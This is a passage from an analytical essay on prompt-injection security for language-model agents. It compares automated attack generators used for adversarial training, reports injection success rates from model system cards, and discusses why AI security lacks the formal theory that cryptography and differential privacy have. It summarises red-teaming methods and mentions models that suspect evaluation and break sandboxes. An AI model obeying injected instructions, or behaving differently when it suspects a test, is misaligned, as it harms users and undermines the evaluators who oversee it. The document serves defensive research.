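Each tool attacked two small models on 560 pairs of tasks from AgentDyn, each pair made up of a user's task and an attacker's task. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. He and colleagues then trained each model on each set of attacks in two ways, by having it imitate correct behaviour and by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing the user's task without obeying the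 attacker. They tested the resulting agents on 40 pairs from AgentDojo with three kinds of attack not used in training. The table gives the success rate of the most effective of the three.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19 of 40) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 12.5% (5 of 40) |
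| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 20.0% (8 of 40) |

The tool that found more attacks thus produced the weaker defence in three of four comparisons, but chance could explain this. If each comparison were a fair coin toss, at least three would go this way 31% of the time, and three of the four differences are only one or two tasks. Even the largest difference, 19 against 11, would arise by chance roughly one time in ten if the two agents were equally robust and the samples independent. The Llama comparisons also hardly test the effect of a larger collection, because the two collections were similar in size, with 1,783 attacks found by PISmith and 1,671 by RL-Hammer. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) adds that the team chose the 40 pairs because simple attacks had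 already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates describe known weak spots.

The study is therefore weak evidence that a larger collection makes an agent worse. It better supports He and colleagues' more modest conclusion that finding more attacks does not guarantee a more robust agent.

Their explanation is that both tools keep rewording a few successful strategies. To check this, they had a language model rate, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies in each collection explained attacks of a kind that neither tool had produced. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after about the first fifth of the run. He and colleagues' own tool, PIPETTE, earns a reward for strategies it has not used before, and its score reached about 0.60. Adaptive attacks succeeded against agents trained with PIPETTE on at most 10% of the 40 pairs.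 But PIPETTE also changes the training method, so this result alone does not show how much the greater variety helped.

If the explanation is right, it also affects how to count failed attacks. Suppose 300 attacks are rewordings of ten strategies, and all versions of a strategy succeed or fail together. Then 300 failures provide only as much evidence as ten independent trials, and the 95% upper bound on the success rate rises from 1% to 26%.

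### Rates that developers report

Anthropic publishes success rates for prompt injection in its system cards, the reports it releases with new models. Several of the cards use tests by the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and VentureBeat gives those for Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the rates for Opus 4.8 and for Opus 5, from July. The last column below shows the success rate over repeated attempts that the single-attempt rate would imply if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed everywhere.

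| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| | | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The measured success rates are always lower than they would be if attempts were independent, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. Repeated attempts still raised the success rate tenfold for Opus 5, so a success rate is of little use without the number of attempts.

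Results also depend on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but on a graphical interface, 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time even with safeguards. For Opus 5 in a browser, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes across 129 test scenarios. By the earlier calculation, that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, provided the scenarios are a random sample of those the agent will meet.

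Models released since then seem to be at least as resistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model to date on the external prompt-injection benchmark. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. In October, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), the small Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It was weaker than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mostly in tasks with a graphical interface.

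These figures support comparisons between models that faced the same test. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap between Opus 5 and the other two was large enough that a company choosing among them in July had good reason to consider it. The figures don't show how often attacks will succeed against a company's own agent, which will have different tools, data and attackers.

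The model may also behave differently outside the test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A larger sample does not help, since it only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when it suspects a test.

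### Proofs of coverage and prices

A finite set of tests can be conclusive if a theory lets us prove that the tests cover every case. Suppose a reference monitor decides whether to allow a call using only the name of the tool and the labels on its input. With 20 tools and two labels, S and U, there are 20 × 4 = 80 cases, because an input can carry either label, both or neither. If somebody proves that nothing else affects the decision, testing all 80 shows what the monitor will do for any possible email. Nobody can divide a language model's inputs into classes like this, because that would require a proof that the model treats differently worded emails alike. Certified robustness methods can establish this only for inputs within a small distance of each other.

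A benchmark samples only some of the ways a model might obey an injected instruction, whereas Dongol's fence theorem covers all of them within its stated conditions. Dongol used the proof assistant Isabelle to check the theorem and the verdicts on whether 25 example agents were secure. For each insecure agent, the method produced a specific leak that a developer can use as a test.

When no proof can rule out every attack, a proved minimum price would still be useful. If an attempt costs the attacker c and succeeds with probability p, and success is worth g, the attack pays on average when

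c < p·g

A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeds 0.2% of the time, so an attack that gains £1,000 when it succeeds is profitable on average if each attempt costs less than £2. An email costs far less than that. The owner could make attempts more expensive or limit what a successful attack can gain, for instance by capping payments.

Testing cannot establish the minimum cost of an attack. If a red team breaks a system for £500, the cheapest attack costs at most £500, but it might cost £5. Goldwasser and Micali's reduction gives a lower limit on the computation needed to break their encryption, since anyone who can break it with little computation can also recognise quadratic residues with little computation. Nasr and colleagues note that a defence that a cluster of processors can break within a day has no comparable hardness. For attacks on a language model's behaviour, researchers have measured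 the resources that particular methods need, as Shilov and colleagues did for their attention gates, but nobody has proved a useful minimum over all methods.

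## Why the theory is missing, and the case for building it

Researchers were asking for a theory of security before anyone had built an agent on a language model. In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) pointed out that cryptography made a lot of progress once researchers formally defined the security game. Machine learning had a comparable definition for privacy but none for security. Papernot asked whether a security definition should concern the training data, the algorithm or both; whether it should cover attacks during training as well as on the finished model; and how to state it for every kind of data, not only images.

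Eight years later, Villa and colleagues' game covers both training and use for any kind of data, but nobody can yet apply it to a real system because nobody can compute its predicate.

### The age of the field

The simplest explanation is that the field is young. Public-key encryption also went some years without a definition of security. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed it in 1976, and Goldwasser and Micali's paper defining its security appeared in 1984. Language-model agents have been in wide use for less time than that.

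However, a field does not develop a theory just by getting older. Anderson described the reference monitor in 1972, and most ordinary software still comes without any proof of security. *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (Herley and van Oorschot, 2017) reviewed about a decade of efforts, many of them government-funded, to create a "science of security". It found no agreement on what such a science would be, and no clear sign that research under that label followed scientific practice better than other security research.

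One of their examples concerns passwords. In the late 1970s, researchers recommended that passwords include digits and special characters, on the assumption that users would then choose strings that look random. The researchers also recommended that computers store passwords only in scrambled form, which made the assumption hard to check. Hardly anybody tried to check it for three decades, and when researchers did, they found that the rules did not have the predicted effect.

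Herley and van Oorschot argue that intelligent opponents don't make security a special case, since biologists also study pathogens that evolve. But they warn against "crypto-envy". Cryptography's methods suit much of computer security poorly, because real systems are messy and involve people. An agent that takes instructions in ordinary language is messier still, but some of the gap in theory is older than AI.

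### Networks whose behaviour nobody can predict

Another obstacle, according to Papernot, is that almost all learning algorithms rely on the model getting the same kind of data in use as in training. In Papernot's example, an insurer trains a model to sort people into three groups: high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. If the insurer gives it a short-sighted person's records, the model must still choose one of the three. Attackers deliberately look for inputs like this, and nobody has a precise way to predict a model's response to them from its performance in training.

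The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has made this problem part of its Alignment Project. *Learning Theory*, one of the project's research agendas, points out that infinitely many functions fit any set of training data but behave differently on other inputs. The function a network learns depends on the training method, the architecture and other choices, in ways no current theory predicts. Researchers mostly explain a model's failures on unfamiliar inputs after they happen.

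This is a good explanation for the lack of guarantees that rely on the model, but not for the lack of other guarantees. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee holds although nobody can predict what else the model learned, and LLMbda's theorems hold even if the model misbehaves.

Cryptographers also rely on unproved assumptions, but they trust them because skilled people have tried for decades to refute them and failed. Skilled people who try to make language models misbehave usually succeed. A theory of generalisation might eventually explain why, but it would not by itself provide a property of models that researchers could safely assume in a proof.

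### Separate communities

Cryptographers, systems researchers and machine-learning researchers have largely worked apart, which may be why they use the incompatible threat models that Zhou and colleagues found. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) reports on a workshop that Schmidt Sciences, RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks held to bring these fields together. The paper recommends a common reference architecture for agents, similar to the OSI model, which divides network communication into seven layers and gives engineers a shared vocabulary.

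The explanation is less convincing now than it was in 2018. Goldwasser, whose work with Micali helped to found modern cryptography, has also worked on backdoors in trained models. Villa and colleagues applied methods from cryptography to AI, and Garby and colleagues applied methods from programming languages. This work has produced theorems, but it is still difficult to specify what an agent should do.

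### What researchers get credit for

The organisers of the NeurIPS workshop want to get away from a "cat-and-mouse game of attacks and defenses". Herley and van Oorschot record similar complaints about computer security in general. At a 2016 panel, for example, someone compared the field to medicine and objected that publishing attacks does little to make the patient better. Herley and van Oorschot's own, more specific criticism is that an attack on a system nobody believed was secure tests no hypothesis, so others learn little from it.

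Some attack papers do overturn a belief. Engineers once assumed that attackers could not make a computer behave maliciously without adding their own code. Researchers refuted this by building attacks entirely from pieces of legitimate code. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on twelve defences also overturned a belief, because the defences' designers had reported low attack success rates.

Cryptographers work under the same pressure to publish, but they have a theory. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, report that the field's preprint server received fewer than four papers a week in 2002 and 24 a week in 2018. This pressure produced many proofs, some wrong, because the leading conferences expected a proof with every new design. Reviewers could expect one only because the field already had definitions. The emphasis on attacks in AI security may therefore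 be as much a result of the missing theory as a cause of it.

### Fast-changing and closed systems

Nichols and colleagues observe that developers are rapidly redesigning agents' architectures, communication protocols and components, so a proof about one version may not apply to the next. Herley and van Oorschot make the same point about web browsers, where a result may not hold for last month's version.

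Definitions last much longer than systems, though. A 2026 theorem by Garby and colleagues concerns a property that Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982, and Anderson's three conditions for a reference monitor apply to an agent's tool calls as well as they did to files. Rapid change is a reason to prove properties of the software around a model, since that software can stay the same when developers replace the model.

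Companies also keep the weights and training data of their leading models secret. This stops outsiders from checking some assumptions, such as LLMbda's assumption that the provider keeps conversations separate. But secrecy cannot explain why definitions are missing, since even Llama and Qwen models, which anyone can download, have no general guarantee against prompt injection.

### What led to a definition of secure encryption

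We can test these explanations against the history of cryptography. For centuries, people judged a cipher mainly by whether anybody had broken it. Public-key encryption made that standard look inadequate, because an eavesdropper could now confirm a guess about a message without breaking the cipher. It also tied security to problems in number theory, and the new field of complexity theory gave researchers a precise meaning for "efficient". Encryption was also an easy task to specify.

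Cryptographic practice changed slowly. Koblitz and Menezes say proofs became central to cryptography in the late 1990s. The Digital Signature Algorithm, which the US National Security Agency proposed earlier that decade, was adopted despite lacking a proof. Papernot credits formal analysis with improving TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, over successive versions leading to TLS 1.3 in 2018.

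AI security now has many visible failures and can borrow a vocabulary of games, labels and monitors. It has neither a task that is easy to specify nor an assumption about models that has survived serious attempts to refute it.

### What led to differential privacy

Data owners used to remove people's names to protect their privacy. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney showed that this gave little protection when she identified the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in supposedly anonymous data. Researchers proposed stricter rules for blurring records, and others found ways around those rules, much as researchers now find ways around defences for language models.

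In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim helped to break this cycle by proving that a system which answers too many questions about a data set too accurately lets an attacker reconstruct almost all of it. To prevent this when the attacker can ask somewhat more questions than there are records, the errors in the answers must grow at least roughly as the square root of the number of records. For 10,000 records, that means errors of around 100, ignoring constants. The theorem applied to every possible design, so researchers knew that protecting the data meant giving up some accuracy or limiting the number of questions. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith published the definition of differential privacy, which lets designers work within this limit by setting a budget for the total privacy loss across all answers.

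Two of the best-known failures of anonymisation, involving AOL's search records and Netflix's film ratings, came to light after that definition appeared, so they probably did more to persuade companies and governments to use differential privacy than to inspire it.

In both histories, a few theorists found a definition that fitted the problem. Neither seems to have depended on slower technology, new rewards for researchers or open commercial systems. This suggests that the lack of a workable definition matters more than most of the other explanations, although two cases are weak evidence, and both concern problems that somebody solved.

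AI security has no impossibility theorem as broad as Dinur and Nissim's. Ball and colleagues rule out certain filters that use little compute, and Bhatt and colleagues rule out certain ways of rewriting prompts, but designers can avoid both limits. ARIA wants more such results because "one impossibility result can eliminate an entire design space".

Noninterference and Dongol's relative security, like differential privacy, do not require anyone to interpret an output, so they may be better starting points than a predicate like the one from Villa and colleagues.

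Differential privacy also benefited because privacy and usefulness do not always conflict. Papernot describes PATE, a method that trains several models on separate parts of a sensitive data set and has them vote on each answer. When its designers released an answer only if the models strongly agreed, the answers became more accurate and revealed less about any one person.

### How proven systems have failed

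Koblitz and Menezes have criticised "provable security" since 2004, and their objections apply to any attempt to copy cryptography's success. In 2009, for example, Yehuda Lindell published what he called "a rigorous proof of security" for a method by which two Bluetooth devices agree on a key. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann presented an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations. In a quarter of attempts, both devices adopted a key that the attacker knew. The devices send each other points with two coordinates, and the owner checks that both screens show the same number. In Lindell's proof, that number depends on both coordinates of each point, but in real devices it depended on only one.

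In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that a simplified model of TLS encryption was secure. The model left out padding, the filler that brings a message up to a standard length, and in 2003 other researchers used the padding to recover parts of messages. The designers changed the protocol in 2006. A new proof in 2011 assumed that attackers could not tell why a server had rejected a message, but an attack in 2013 showed that they could, from small differences in timing.

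Even a correct proof about the right system may guarantee very little security. A reduction shows that breaking a scheme takes at least some fraction of the work needed to solve a hard problem, and the fraction can be tiny. If the problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the reduction loses a factor of 2⁴⁰, the proof guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2⁸⁸ steps. Koblitz and Menezes found that, at the recommended settings for one pseudorandom bit generator, the proof's upper limit on the attacker's running time was negative, so the proof covered no attackers.

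AI security already has its own examples of the main kinds of failure:

| What went wrong | Cryptography | AI security |
|---|---|---|
| The real system differs from the one in the theory | Bluetooth's check number | A flaw in how CaMeL's interpreter tracked labels |
| The definition leaves out something attackers can do | Timing attacks on TLS | Certified robustness does not cover entirely new prompts |
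| The assumption is false or has little support | Four variants of one assumption about "multilinear maps", all since refuted | SmoothLLM assumes that attacks stop working after a few typing errors |
| The proof is wrong | Ten notable proofs, seven of them from two leading conferences | Cheng and colleagues' certificates for changed tokens |

Koblitz and Menezes object to the word "proof", which suggests certainty to outsiders, and would prefer "argument", but they do not want cryptographers to give up proofs. They accept that a proof forces designers to be precise and rules out some kinds of attack, so that testers can concentrate on the rest. Herley and van Oorschot similarly write that a formal guarantee "concentrates doubt on the assumptions". This benefit is modest, but the owner of an agent protected only by training lacks it, because an attack could come from almost any text the agent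 reads.

Checking proofs by machine removes only one of the failures in the table. A proof checker would have rejected Cheng and colleagues' theorem, but it would have accepted a correct proof about the wrong version of Bluetooth. Researchers had already analysed one option in TLS 1.3 by hand and with automated tools when Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found an attack on it in 2019 that made a client misidentify the party it was connected to. Drucker and Gueron warned that such tools can give wrong or incomplete results if the underlying model omits an assumption.

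ARIA wants researchers to automate writing security proofs as well as checking them. If that makes proofs easy to produce, good definitions and realistic descriptions of systems will be the scarce part, and people will have to judge whether a machine has proved the right thing.

### Managing attacks as banks manage fraud

Other sceptics doubt that owners of real systems need guarantees. Papernot cites the computer scientist Butler Lampson, who argued that no real-world system is perfectly secure. It is easy to break into a house or forge a credit card, and people balance the cost of protection against the cost of recovering from an attack. On this view, the owner of an agent should treat prompt injection as a bank treats card fraud, by expecting some losses, watching for them and limiting their size.

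This view has a lot of merit. Banks reduce fraud without a formal definition of an honest customer, and people who waited for a complete theory of security would have to do without most of today's AI agents.

But the comparison with fraud is too optimistic in some respects. A bank can often reverse a payment, but nobody can make a stranger forget a leaked password. Banks also learn about most fraud from their customers, while a leak may go unnoticed. Papernot thinks reliable records of attacks on machine-learning systems are particularly hard to keep, because the link between a model's training and its later behaviour is so poorly understood.

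Scale is another problem. Koblitz and Menezes point out that the classic definitions in cryptography considered an attack on a single user. If an attack succeeds against one user with a small probability ε, an attacker who tries it on n users can expect nε successes. An email that takes over one assistant in 100,000 may seem an acceptable risk to each owner, but an attacker who sends it to a million assistants would compromise about ten.

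A system can manage losses and still provide guarantees. For example, a reference monitor can enforce a cap on payments, a typical fraud control, whatever the model does.

### What the calls for foundations ask for

Herley and van Oorschot argue that calls for "more science" achieve little unless they rule some kinds of research in or out. Recent calls for foundations of AI security vary in how well they do this.

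The NeurIPS workshop's organisers pose three questions. The first is how to formalise the security of language models, and what role theory should play in making systems secure. The second is how to design evaluations that are reproducible and hard to game. The third is whether secure systems have to be less useful, or whether only current designs have this drawback. The third question is the most precise, because a theorem or a working system could settle it for a given kind of task.

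UK AISI's questions are more technical. One is whether theory can put an upper limit on the harm that an attacker with a given amount of influence could cause, which might range from a typo in a patient's notes to a hundredfold overdose. Another is how quickly a model forgets its safety training when developers keep fine-tuning it, and whether anybody can prove an upper limit on that rate. A third is how to restrict what a system can do in the small share ε of cases where its training method doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Answers to the first two would help designers who have to rely on the model itself, while a reference monitor could already help with the third.

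In the United States, the National Academies held a meeting on research priorities on 20 and 21 April 2026 at the request of the National Science Foundation. The National Academies' agenda, *Securing AI Systems* (2026), lists one session to define "AI security" and distinguish it from cybersecurity and AI safety, and others on threat models, agents, evaluation and adapting older principles such as least privilege. These topics are broad enough to include almost any current research, so this is the least specific of the calls by Herley and van Oorschot's standard.

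ARIA has the most detailed plan. It wants to establish "Formal AI Security" as a discipline, with definitions of attackers, security games, proofs of what is possible and impossible, and provable defences against prompt injection. It expects to make progress on secure dealings between agents without waiting for reliable models, even if the agents are "stupid" and "misaligned".

ARIA compares its aim to what Claude Shannon did for communication. Engineers had built digital communication systems before Shannon defined information mathematically, but his definition turned a collection of practical tricks into a theory. Herley and van Oorschot quote a warning Shannon gave in 1956, when other fields were adopting that theory. He wrote that whether a human being behaves like an ideal decoder is an experimental question, not a mathematical one. Likewise, any theory that relies on an assumption about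 how a language model behaves needs experiments to test that assumption.

ARIA has also committed money through its Scaling Trust programme, whose total budget it puts at nearly £50 million. From December 2025 to February 2026, it funded short exploratory projects, some of them on the theory of AI security. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) set a first deadline of 24 March, and the agency now reviews further proposals every quarter. For fundamental research, ARIA plans to support three research centres and between four and 12 smaller teams, with £100,000 to £3 million each. Formal AI security is one of three main topics in that part of the programme, alongside physical security and agents that design their own security protocols, so it will receive only a fraction of the total.

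The programme also includes the Arena, a public competition in which agents try to complete tasks while others try to make them break their security policies. ARIA had planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects it to open in early 2027. Scores will reflect usefulness and security.

The research grants last three to 18 months, although ARIA may renew them. Differential privacy appeared three years after Dinur and Nissim's theorem, and the definition of secure encryption took longer. The first grants are therefore more likely to produce partial results than a definition the whole field accepts.
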